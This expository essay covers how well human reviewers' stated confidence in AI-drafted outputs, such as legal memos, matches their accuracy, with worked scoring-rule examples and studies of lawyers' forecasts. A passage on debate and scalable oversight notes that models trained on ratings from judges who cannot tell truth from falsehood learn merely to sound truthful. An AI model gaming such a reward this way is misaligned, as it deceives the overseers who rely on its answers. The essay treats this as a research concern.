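# How well human reviewers' confidence in AI outputs matches their accuracy in law and other expert fields

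## What it means to be confident in an AI output

Lawyers, doctors, accountants and other specialists now spend part of their time checking conclusions that AI systems have drafted, and the people who depend on those checks often want to know how sure the specialist is. Suppose an AI research tool has written a memo for a law firm, concluding that a non-compete clause in a client's contract is unenforceable. A lawyer reads the memo, looks up two of the cases it cites, finds nothing wrong and writes "80%" at the top. The lawyer is a reviewer, a person who judges whether an AI system's output is correct. The 80% is the reviewer's confidence, the stated probability that the conclusion is correct. A partner at the firm will want to know whether memos marked 80% turn out right about four times in five, but first needs to know exactly what the lawyer was 80% sure of.

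### Three things a reviewer can be sure of

When a lawyer says they are 80% confident in an AI tool's memo about a clause, the figure could describe any of three things. It could be their confidence in the answer they reached before opening the memo, their confidence that the memo's conclusion is correct, or the chance that they would have noticed a mistake, such as a misread statute. The same lawyer can consistently give very different numbers for each. For example, a lawyer who seldom handles employment law might give 50% to their own view of the clause, 85% to the memo because the tool has a good record on such questions, and 30% to the chance that an hour's reading would have exposed a mistake.

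Researchers who want to distinguish people's confidence in an AI's answer from their own answer to the question have to ask about each separately. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people multiple-choice questions with the answer and explanation from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Participants first gave the probability that the model's answer was right, then chose their own answer.

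Self-confidence matters to review mainly because it affects whether people take the AI's advice. Too much self-confidence leads people to reject good advice, and they accept bad advice when they have too little. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), participants accepted 16% of the AI's recommendations when they felt sure of themselves. When they felt unsure, they accepted 39.8%, even where the AI was right only 51% of the time.

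A reviewer who reports high "confidence in my evaluation" may be sure that the AI output is wrong. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), software engineering students judged 962 AI outputs as perfect, slightly flawed or badly wrong, and separately rated their confidence in each judgment. They judged only five outputs badly wrong, with an average confidence of 4.6 out of 5, and reading that score as confidence in the AI would reverse its meaning. A reviewer who is 90% sure that a memo is wrong gives it a 10% chance of being right.

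People discussing AI talk least about confidence in the check, but auditors have an official term for its counterpart, "detection risk." The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US public companies, defines it in *AS 1101* as the risk that an auditor's procedures will miss a material misstatement that exists. The auditor separately assesses the risk that the accounts contain a misstatement to begin with. The higher that risk, the lower detection risk has to be, and the more evidence the auditor must gather.

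Experimenters can measure the equivalent for AI outputs by planting errors and counting how many reviewers catch. Biro and colleagues did this with AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to the account in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

People seem to distinguish between believing an answer and being able to verify it. In the pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 88% of the participants who had consulted ChatGPT on one problem believed that their solution was correct, while 71% felt able to prove it. On another problem the figures were 94% and 80%. Each pair of figures comes from only about twenty people, and the ability to prove an answer was self-reported. The percentage who felt able to prove their answer may be well above the rate at which the same people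 would catch a planted error.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a staff retreat and offered them AI-written advice. Participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information. Those who were more confident in themselves asked for advice less often, while those who were more confident in the AI asked for it more often. The researchers had also left an important step out of the advice without telling participants. Of the plans written with the advice, 15% included the missing step, compared with 30% of those written without it. Neither confidence rating predicted who would include it. The researchers treat this null result with caution because so few plans included the step, but it is at least a warning against using either rating as a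 measure of how well someone checks an AI's output.

General trust in a tool differs from confidence in a particular output. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. It describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as behaviour that varies from case to case, and it cites evidence that trust scores do not show whether people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A reviewer who reports only their trust in a research tool gives every memo the same number, but a lawyer who thinks highly of the tool can still have only 40% confidence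 in one memo because a key case looks out of date.

### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. If the lawyer marks fifty memos at 80% and forty prove right, the lawyer is well calibrated at that level. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, define it in the same way for people and machines: someone who repeatedly reports 75% confidence should be right 75% of the time. A single case settles almost nothing. If a court enforces the clause, the memo was wrong, but a well-calibrated reviewer expects one memo in five at the 80% mark to be wrong. (This takes for granted that a court ruling, or something like it, fixes the right answer, which in law is often open to dispute.)

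Reviewers are overconfident when their confidence exceeds the share of their judgments that prove right. A lawyer who is 80 percent confident in each of fifty memos is overconfident by 20 percentage points if only thirty are right, and underconfident by 16 points if forty-eight are right.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to correct conclusions than to incorrect ones. A reviewer who is 85% confident in most sound memos and 40% confident in most unsound ones discriminates well, whether or not those percentages match how often memos with those ratings are sound. Psychologists usually call this ability metacognitive sensitivity. They use "metacognitive bias" for a general tendency to report high or low confidence.

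A person's confidence can be badly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and the reverse is also possible. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine someone who answers 60% of the questions on a general-knowledge test correctly. She gives 90% confidence to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is badly overconfident, but her ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, use a more extreme case, with 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. A colleague who also got 60% right but said "60%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but those ratings would give no help in finding the errors.

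The first person is a much better reviewer for a law firm, as long as someone there knows her habits. The firm can learn from her past record that she gives wrong answers a mark of 80%, and interpret her marks accordingly. It can't do the same with her colleague's marks, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong. A reviewer needs to know the subject to provide that information. Fleming and Lau point out that a person who is purely guessing cannot tell good answers from bad, since the good ones are right only by chance.

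The base rate is the share of all outputs under review that are correct. If 90 of 100 memos from an AI tool are correct, the base rate is 90%. A reviewer who can't tell correct memos from incorrect ones can still look well calibrated by reporting 90% confidence in every memo, because that matches the base rate. If the same reviewer kept reporting 90% in an area of law where the tool is right 60% of the time, they would be overconfident by 30 percentage points.

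How confident a lawyer should be in a memo that passes review also depends on both the base rate and the share of errors the review catches. Suppose 80 of every 100 memos are right and the lawyer never objects to a right one. If the lawyer catches 90% of the wrong memos, two of the twenty get through, and 80 of the 82 memos that pass are right, or about 98%. If the lawyer catches 30%, roughly the physicians' rate, fourteen get through, and 80 of the 94 that pass are right, or about 85%. An hour of careful reading that finds no errors can feel like strong evidence, but in the second case it justifies raising confidence in the memo by only five percentage points.

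### What the number is for

The most obvious use of a reviewer's confidence rating is deciding which outputs get a second review. A firm might send every memo rated below 80% to another lawyer. If the first reviewer is overconfident and rates wrong memos at 90%, those memos go to clients after one check. An underconfident reviewer rates sound memos at 70%, so the second lawyer spends the week checking them and has less time for the few memos that need a second review.

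Whether calibration matters depends on how the firm chooses which memos to send on. If it sends on the lowest-rated fifth of one reviewer's memos, however high or low those ratings are, only discrimination matters. If it pools the memos of several reviewers, calibration matters too, because sound memos that a cautious reviewer rated low take the place of bad memos that a bold reviewer rated too high.

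Confidence can also decide how much each reviewer's opinion counts. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes schemes in which the more confident party makes the final decision, or in which an algorithm weights each party by its uncertainty. Under the first scheme, a generalist who is 95% sure that a memo is right overrules a specialist who is 70% sure that it is wrong. If the generalist says 95% about everything, the firm in effect stops consulting the specialist. Underconfidence does the same harm, since a specialist who says 70% but should have said 97% is overruled when they should have prevailed.

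Weighting also assumes that the opinions are independent, which they may not be when one comes from an AI. Li and colleagues had 270 people predict incomes, first alone, then with an AI that displayed its confidence, then alone again. People's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's level and stayed there after they stopped using the AI, though immediate feedback on whether their answers were right weakened the effect. Averaging a reviewer's confidence with the AI's may therefore partly count the AI's confidence twice.

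Reviewers also use their own confidence to decide when to stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who searches a draft for a possible defect. If the defect is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each extra minute adds less to that chance, and the point at which another minute is no longer worthwhile depends on how often the worker believes drafts are wrong.

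In Lijo's illustration, a defect takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to fix, and leads to a loss of 600 minutes if missed. When one draft in ten is defective, the best plan is to check each draft for about 12 minutes, which leaves a defect in 0.85% of drafts. A worker who believes that only one draft in a hundred is defective stops in under a minute and leaves a defect in 8.5%. The shorter check saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra missed defects turn that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who distrusts the drafts by the same factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes.

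The exact figures depend on the assumed shape of the search, and a task where a missed error does little harm would justify far less checking. But Lijo proves that, for any pattern of detection, a worker who overrates the drafts never checks more or lets fewer defects through than one who rates them correctly. Lijo tested the model with an AI reviewer, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. When told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than a correctly informed one. It passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, while the correctly informed reviewer passed none.

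Human reviewers also decide too early. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two debaters argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. The judge could end the debate after any round. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after the first round, before either side could rebut the other.

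The same experiment shows how a reviewer's confidence can become a training signal. Each debater's score rose with the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. The main experiment used human debaters, but the design is meant for training AI systems to win such debates, with the judge's probability as the reward. Developers already train language models on human ratings of their outputs. Michael and colleagues warn that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches models merely to sound truthful.

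An overconfident judge who rates a persuasive falsehood 95% likely to be true gives it nearly the full reward, and training then makes such answers more likely. If a judge is underconfident and always stays near 50%, honest and dishonest answers earn almost the same reward, so the system has little to learn from.

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a field that develops methods for people to supervise AI systems on questions they could not answer alone. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the field has made progress in limited settings, but no leading AI company has been documented using such protocols in production. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) includes some more ordinary proposals that start with the reviewers: choosing and training judges carefully, and designing interfaces that take them straight to the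 decisions that matter.

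## How stated confidence is scored

To score its reviewers, a firm has to compare their stated probabilities with the actual results. Suppose two lawyers review the same 100 memos from an AI tool, and 80 prove correct. Reviewer A gives every memo an 80% chance of being correct, which matches the overall result exactly. Reviewer B gives 70 memos a 95% chance, and 63 of them (90%) are correct. B gives the other 30 a 50% chance, and 17 of them (about 57%) are correct. B's probabilities match the results less closely than A's, but a partner who has time to recheck only 30 memos should still prefer B's review. The 30 memos B doubted contain 13 of the 20 errors. A rated every memo the same, so the partner would have to pick 30 at random, and those would contain about six errors.

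### Four measures

In the formulas below, r is the reviewer's stated probability that a conclusion is correct, and x is the outcome, which is 1 if the conclusion is correct and 0 if it isn't.

The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better:

Brier score = average of (r − x)²

A's penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each correct memo and 0.64 for each wrong one, averaging 0.16. B's penalty is 0.0025 for a correct memo marked 95%, 0.9025 for a wrong memo marked 95%, and 0.25 for any memo marked 50%, averaging 0.14. Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) writes it as a negative number and counts both possible outcomes, so A's 0.16 would be −0.32 in that notation.

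The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the reviewer gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = average of log₂(r) for correct conclusions and log₂(1 − r) for wrong ones

Scores closer to zero are better. A reviewer who always says 50% gets −1, while A gets −0.72 and B gets −0.65. Gneiting and Raftery trace this rule back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the judgments into bands of confidence and measures how far each band is off:

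ECE = sum over bands of (share of judgments in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

A's ECE is 0. B's is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.067, or about 0.055.

AUC compares every correct conclusion with every wrong one:

AUC = (pairs where the correct one got higher confidence + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The hundred memos give 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one correct and one incorrect memo. B gave the correct memo the higher mark in 819 pairs and the same mark in 662. Counting each tie as half, B's AUC is 0.72, and A's is 0.5 because all of A's pairs are ties. The treatment of ties matters when reviewers use a few round numbers. Steyvers and colleagues, who used ECE and AUC to measure people's confidence in AI answers, print a formula that gives ties no credit. Under that formula, A would get 0 and B would get 0.51.

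Reviewer A scores better than B on ECE but worse on the other three measures. ECE also depends on how the confidence bands are drawn. If a single band covered everything from 50% upwards, B's average confidence would be 81.5% and B's accuracy 80%, so B's ECE would fall to 0.015. This is because B's overconfidence about the 70 memos would largely cancel out the underconfidence about the 30.

Neither ECE nor AUC is a good basis for reviewers' pay. Reviewer A got a perfect ECE just by writing the base rate on every memo. AUC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, so Reviewer B could have written 51% and 50% and still had an AUC of 0.72.

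### Why honest reporting gives the best score

A scoring rule is proper if a reviewer who knows how it works cannot raise their expected score by reporting a confidence other than the one they hold, and strictly proper if doing so always lowers it.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose a reviewer believes that a memo has probability p of being correct and reports r. The penalty will be (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, so:

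expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= r² − 2pr + p

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reviewer's report affects only the first term, which is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. So the reviewer does best by reporting p.

If the penalty were the plain gap between r and x, without squaring, any reviewer who is more than 50% sure would do best to report 100%. The expected penalty would be p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which equals p + r(1 − 2p). When p is above one half, 1 − 2p is negative, so the penalty falls as r rises. For example, a reviewer who is 80% sure would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting 100%.

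The table also includes a third reviewer, who states 100% confidence in every memo without opening any of them. This reviewer ranks first on the linear penalty and last on the Brier score.

| Measure | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic score (closer to 0 is better) | −0.72 | −0.65 | minus infinity |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.055 | 0.20 |
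| AUC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Linear penalty (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. A reviewer who believes p but states r has an expected score of p log(r) + (1 − p) log(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p. Counting how often the reviewer leaned the right way is proper but not strictly proper, because 51% and 99% receive the same score.

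During the 1970s researchers turned these rules into a general method for assessing forecasts, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The statistician Leonard Savage described in 1971 what proper rules have in common, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version. If the score is treated as a reward, a curve can show what an honest reviewer expects to earn at each level of belief. For a proper rule this curve is convex, meaning that it never bulges upwards. A reviewer who reports r but believes something else can expect to earn the height, at their true belief, of a straight line that touches the curve at r. That line never rises above the curve, so misreporting never improves the expected score. Any convex curve therefore yields a proper rule, and there are infinitely many such rules.

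The choice of score can change who ranks higher. If B had written 99% instead of 95% on the 70 memos, B's Brier score would be 0.144, still better than A's 0.16, but B's logarithmic score would be −0.77, worse than A's −0.72. Raising the stated confidence on a memo that turns out wrong from 95% to 99% increases the Brier penalty only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.98, but lowers the logarithmic score from −4.3 to −6.6. One wrong memo marked 100% gives a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no number of good judgments can offset.

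According to Gneiting and Raftery, a proper score for a yes-or-no question is in effect a weighted total over many possible decisions, each with its own threshold. For example, a firm might send out a memo only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%. A firm that releases memos only when it is nearly certain therefore has reason to prefer the logarithmic score. For a firm that mostly uses confidence to sort memos into those that need more work and those that don't, the Brier score is probably the better fit, and under it one wrong answer at 100% confidence can't ruin a reviewer's record.

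### What goes into a Brier score

A's 0.16 and B's 0.14 each combine several things, and some simple algebra separates them. Put all the memos that got the same mark into a group. If the reviewer wrote r on every memo in the group and a share s of them were correct, the group's average penalty is (r − s)² + s(1 − s). This is the same algebra as in the proof above, with the actual share correct in place of the reviewer's belief. Let b be the base rate for the whole set. Averaged over all the memos, s(1 − s) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (s − b)². So:

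Brier score = calibration − resolution + outcome uncertainty

where

calibration = average of (r − s)²

resolution = average of (s − b)²

outcome uncertainty = b(1 − b)

The calibration term penalizes stated confidence that doesn't match how often the memos were accurate. The resolution term rewards sorting the memos into groups that differ in accuracy, so it measures a form of discrimination. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the memos.

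| | Calibration | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Reviewer B | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.160 | 0.140 |

B loses 0.003 through poor calibration and gains 0.023 by sorting the memos. Perfect calibration, with marks of 90% and 57%, would improve B's score only to 0.137. This small penalty could still matter a great deal to a firm that takes B's marks at face value. If the firm sends out all 70 memos that B marks 95%, it expects three or four bad ones and gets seven.

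Comparing the scores of reviewers who worked on different memos is unfair because outcome uncertainty varies between sets of memos. In an area of law where the tool is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who writes 95% on everything has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than B's, without having judged anything. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only for the same set of cases. Forecasters often adjust for difficulty with a skill score, the percentage improvement over a simple strategy. Measured against A's strategy, B's skill score is about 13%. Skill scores generally aren't proper, even when the underlying rule is. For the Brier score, however, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

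### How many judgments it takes

B's record suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it. Of the 70 memos B marked 95%, only 90% were right, but a perfectly calibrated reviewer would get at least seven wrong about 6% of the time by chance.

Researchers often plan tests so that there is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 95% accuracy from 90% within one band of confidence, the number of judgments needed is:

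n = [(1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 185

The square roots measure how much single judgments vary under each accuracy rate. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards, and 0.05 is the gap to detect. B uses the 95% mark on 70% of memos, so the firm would need about 265 memos to collect 185 judgments in that band, and it would need to know whether each of those 185 was right. Worse overconfidence takes fewer judgments to detect, about 53 to tell 95% from 85% and 26 to tell 95% from 80%. Comparing two reviewers, one right 95% of the time in the band and the other 90%, takes about 435 judgments from each, because both rates are uncertain.

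Even B's better Brier score could be luck. The gap between the two reviewers is 0.020, with a standard error of about 0.018, and if the gap stayed that size, it would take over 600 memos to establish it by the same standards. The evidence that B can tell good memos from bad is much stronger. The error rate was 43% among the memos B doubted and 10% among the rest, a gap that would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. A hundred memos can therefore be enough to show that a reviewer discriminates well, but too few to show whether they are well calibrated.

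Steyvers and colleagues had each participant rate 40 answers, which was too little data to calculate ECE for individuals. They calculated AUC for each person but ECE only for whole groups. A group's ECE can look good even if its members are badly calibrated, because one person's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence in the same confidence band.

### Whether people report what they believe

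The proof that honest reports are best assumes that reviewers want the highest expected score. If the score determines their pay, they may also care about risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. The analyst's payment follows the Brier score and equals 100 × [1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest report pays 93.75 for a success and 43.75 for a failure, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the certain 75.

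An employer who knew exactly how much each person disliked risk could adjust the payments to make honesty optimal again. Without that knowledge, fixed payments reveal very little. Liu and Saona show that, in their model, a rule proper for every degree of risk aversion can essentially only pay more when the outcome the person called more likely occurs. Such a rule can show whether a reviewer's confidence is above or below 50%, but it gives a reviewer who is 80% confident no reason to report 80% rather than 60%.

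Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, use a lottery to try to stop risk aversion from distorting people's stated confidence. They offer a fixed prize instead of a variable payment. Once the outcome is known, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins if their squared error is smaller than that number. Someone who says 80% and is right has a squared error of 0.04 and so a 96% chance of winning. Because the participant either wins the prize or doesn't, they can't play safe by aiming for a middling payment. Anyone who wants the prize should report their true belief, since that maximises their chance of winning.

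Hossain and Okui tested this with events whose probabilities participants could work out, and reports were more accurate under the binarized rule than under ordinary quadratic payments. But participants read the instructions for both rules before starting, which might have hinted at the study's purpose. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, therefore compared separate groups, 120 people in all. Participants knew how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red and stated the probability of drawing a red one. When that probability wasn't 50%, risk-averse participants' answers were on average 19 points away from 50% under quadratic payments and 25 points away under the binarized rule. Honest answers would have averaged 32.5 points away, so the binarized rule reduced the bias towards 50% but didn't remove it.

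In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a red urn rather than a blue one had been selected, for example 8 in 10, and asked them to state that chance. All the students read that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning $8. One group also saw their exact chances of winning for any answer they considered. In that group, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that didn't see the numbers. When the true chance wasn't 50%, the figures were 52.8% and 20.3%. False reports in the group that saw the numbers tended towards 50%.

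The payoffs suggest why. The last column below gives the overall chance of winning for someone who knows that red has an 80% chance.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

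When the probability is 80%, saying 70% instead lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but raises the chance of winning if the less likely outcome occurs from 36% to 51%. The overall reduction is small because it equals (r − p)², the square of the gap between the stated probability r and the actual probability p. This term is what makes the Brier score proper. Some participants said afterwards that they stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict who misreported.

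In another version, participants saw their chances of winning only after each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two of ten rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A firm that pays reviewers by Brier score and sends them a monthly statement may teach them to misreport their confidence too. When Danz and colleagues gave participants a calculator for the overall chance of winning, false reports were less frequent, at 32.5%, and no longer tended towards the middle. Participants who got a verbal description of how the prize was decided, but no table of chances, gave false reports 24.5% of the time.

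Repeating a given number is very different from reviewing a memo, but the effect also appeared when participants had to form their own beliefs. The researchers repeated a well-known study of competition in which men had been more confident than women of winning a tournament. Without payoff details, the gap in confidence was 15 percentage points. With the details, it was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In a replication report, Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the data from the original laboratory experiments and confirmed that people's stated beliefs were systematically biased.

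Shading is a particular problem for a firm that scores its reviewers because it can look like good calibration. If B feels 95% sure of the 70 memos but writes 90% to reduce the loss from a bad one, B will appear perfectly calibrated in that band. The firm might conclude that paying for accuracy had corrected B's overconfidence when it had only changed the confidence B reported.

Researchers disagree about whether to pay for accuracy. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper incentives did better than improper ones, and improper ones did better than none. But Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found larger errors under the binarized rule than when they simply asked people for their beliefs, and the rule took participants more time and effort. A reasonable compromise is to evaluate reviewers with a strictly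 proper rule, tell them that honesty gives the best expected score, and keep payoff tables off the screen where they enter their confidence. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding incentives from the people meant to respond to them, and a firm might reasonably feel the same about its staff.

A proper rule may also pay too little to make checking worthwhile. If a firm paid $100 × [1 − (r − x)²] per memo, A would earn $84 on average for writing down the base rate, and B would earn about $86. Few lawyers would spend an hour reading cases for an extra $2. Liu and Saona show that, when payments have a minimum and a maximum, the strongest incentive to gather information comes from a much coarser rule, with one set of payments for every report above the person's starting belief and another for every report below it.

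With an 80% base rate, for instance, the firm could let reviewers either back a memo or doubt it. Backing pays $100 if the memo is right and nothing if it is wrong. Doubting pays $75 if the memo is right and $100 if it is wrong. Someone who knows only the base rate expects $80 either way. B would back the 70 memos and doubt the 30, averaging $88.75, so the reward for judgment rises from about $2 to $8.75 a memo. The drawback is that the firm learns only whether a reviewer's confidence in a memo is above or below 80%. Danz and colleagues, who are concerned with honesty rather than effort, also suggest asking coarser questions, such as whether a belief lies above a threshold that matters for the decision. That may be enough for a firm that only needs to know which memos to check again.

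### What every rule assumes

All of these formulas contain x, so someone has to find out whether each conclusion was right. Courts never rule on most memos, and the ones whose outcomes a firm does learn are seldom a random sample. If a second lawyer checks only the 30 memos that B marked 50%, the firm learns that 17 were right but nothing about the 70 marked 95%, where B may be overconfident. The firm would also have to check a random sample of those 70, even though they seem least worth checking.

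The rules also assume that the reviewer has no other stake in the outcome. Hossain and Okui note that no scoring rule can reliably extract the true probability of someone who has a stake without fully knowing their preferences. For example, a partner who persuaded the firm to buy the AI tool gains when its memos hold up, and a proper score doesn't cancel out that interest.

Finally, the reviewer must not be able to change the outcome. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) warns that when people choose an action and then report a belief tied to it, paying for the belief can distort the action. Suppose a lawyer finds a serious error in a memo, may correct it, and is then scored on the probability that the final version is right. Leaving the error in and reporting 2% gives an expected Brier penalty of about 0.02, while fixing it and reporting 90% confidence in the result gives 0.09. Both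 reports are honest, but the lawyer gets the better score by leaving the error in. The firm can avoid this by recording the lawyer's confidence before any editing and scoring it against the memo as the AI wrote it.

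## The record of lawyers, doctors and financial auditors judging their own work

Litigators were forecasting the results of their own cases long before anyone asked them to check an AI memo, and each forecast can be compared with the result once the case ends. Those forecasts are the obvious place for a law firm to start if it wants to know how often a lawyer is right when 80% confident.

### The 481 litigators

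The largest set of forecasts by American lawyers about their own cases comes from Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*. They asked lawyers with a case due for trial in the next six to twelve months what the least acceptable win would be, and how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to get that or something better. Once each case was over, they telephoned the lawyer for the outcome and compared it with the original goal.

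About three-fifths of the lawyers filled in the questionnaire at continuing-education seminars. The rest responded to letters sent to 1,700 lawyers picked at random from bar directories. Of those 1,700, the researchers never reached 523, another 272 did no trial work or had no suitable case, and 78 wouldn't state a goal or a probability. Altogether, 859 lawyers gave a forecast, and 481 of them, from 44 states, were still in the study at the end. Most of the others were lost because their trials were postponed, with 331 cases still unfinished when the study ended. This is less worrying than if lawyers had dropped out because their results embarrassed them, but it means the findings describe cases that ended roughly on schedule.

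On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of reaching their goal, and about 57% did. The errors were larger at both ends of the scale. The 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower gave an average of 27%, but 48% of them succeeded. Forecasts between 46% and 65% were about right. Forecasts above 65%, which came from 254 lawyers, more than half the sample, were too high. Of the 55 lawyers who said 86% or more, only 70% succeeded, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

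That press release also says that lawyers who were more than 65% confident were less likely to reach their goals than their less confident colleagues. This looks like a mistake, because the success rate was 70% in the highest confidence band and 48% in the lowest. The forecasts distinguished good prospects from bad ones to some extent, but they were too extreme.

Random error can make low forecasts too low and high forecasts too high, even without wishful thinking. Predictions of something difficult will sometimes miss in either direction, and sorting them by size gathers the accidental overestimates in the top band and the underestimates in the bottom one. Koehler, Brenner and Griffin (2002), in *The Calibration of Expert Judgment*, use the term "overprediction bias" for a different pattern, in which judgments are too high at every level. The litigators' forecasts seem to show some of both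 patterns, since random error wouldn't explain why their average was also too high.

The size of the error also depended on whom the lawyer represented:

| Lawyer for | Average forecast | Reached the goal | Later said they had reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65.1% | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Civil defendant | 65.1% | 62.6% | 70.3% |
| Prosecution | 72.8% | 67.1% | 77.2% |
| Criminal defendant | 50.1% | 43.7% | 60.1% |
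| All | 64.3% | 57.0% | 66.2% |

Years of practice made no difference to lawyers' calibration. Lawyers with ten years or less gave an average forecast of 65% and succeeded 56.8% of the time, while those with more than ten years gave 63% and succeeded 55.4% of the time. Senior lawyers may take harder cases, which would hide some improvement. The researchers also didn't ask how many similar cases each lawyer had handled. Women appeared slightly better calibrated than men because they were equally confident but succeeded more often (64% against 55%), though that difference could be due to chance.

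The last column of the table may help explain why experience did so little. In the follow-up interview, about 66% of the lawyers said they had reached their minimum goal, though the researchers did not remind them what it was. The average forecast of 64% was slightly below that figure, so the lawyers do not look overconfident when judged by their own reports. Two-thirds of the 208 lawyers who had actually fallen short said they were somewhat or very pleased with the outcome.

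All of these lawyers learned how their cases ended, but many compared the result with a goal they had since revised. For example, a litigator might aim for at least $200,000, settle for $150,000 and by then remember $150,000 as the goal. The litigator would count the case as a success and, after twenty like it, would have no reason to make the next forecast more cautious. To learn from the results, the lawyers would have needed a written record of their original goals and their estimated probability of meeting them.

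The researchers also tried to reduce the overconfidence directly. They asked 212 of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before giving a probability. Eighteen wouldn't name any. Those who did mostly pointed to the facts of the case or to the judge and jury, and only 3.2% gave the skill or preparation of a lawyer as their first reason. The average forecast was 64.3% with the exercise and 64.3% without it. (Training trials have tested more demanding methods.)

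These results are an imperfect check on the lawyers' forecasts. Each lawyer chose the goal, so a cautious lawyer could justify a 90% forecast by setting a low goal. Only 31% of the cases went to trial, while 59% settled, so the lawyer usually helped produce the outcome.

In an earlier study, in 1988, Loftus and Wagenaar asked 182 lawyers for the same kind of forecast and also found overconfidence, especially among those who were most confident to begin with. When they asked 84 criminal defence lawyers what they expected such a study to find, just under half expected overconfidence.

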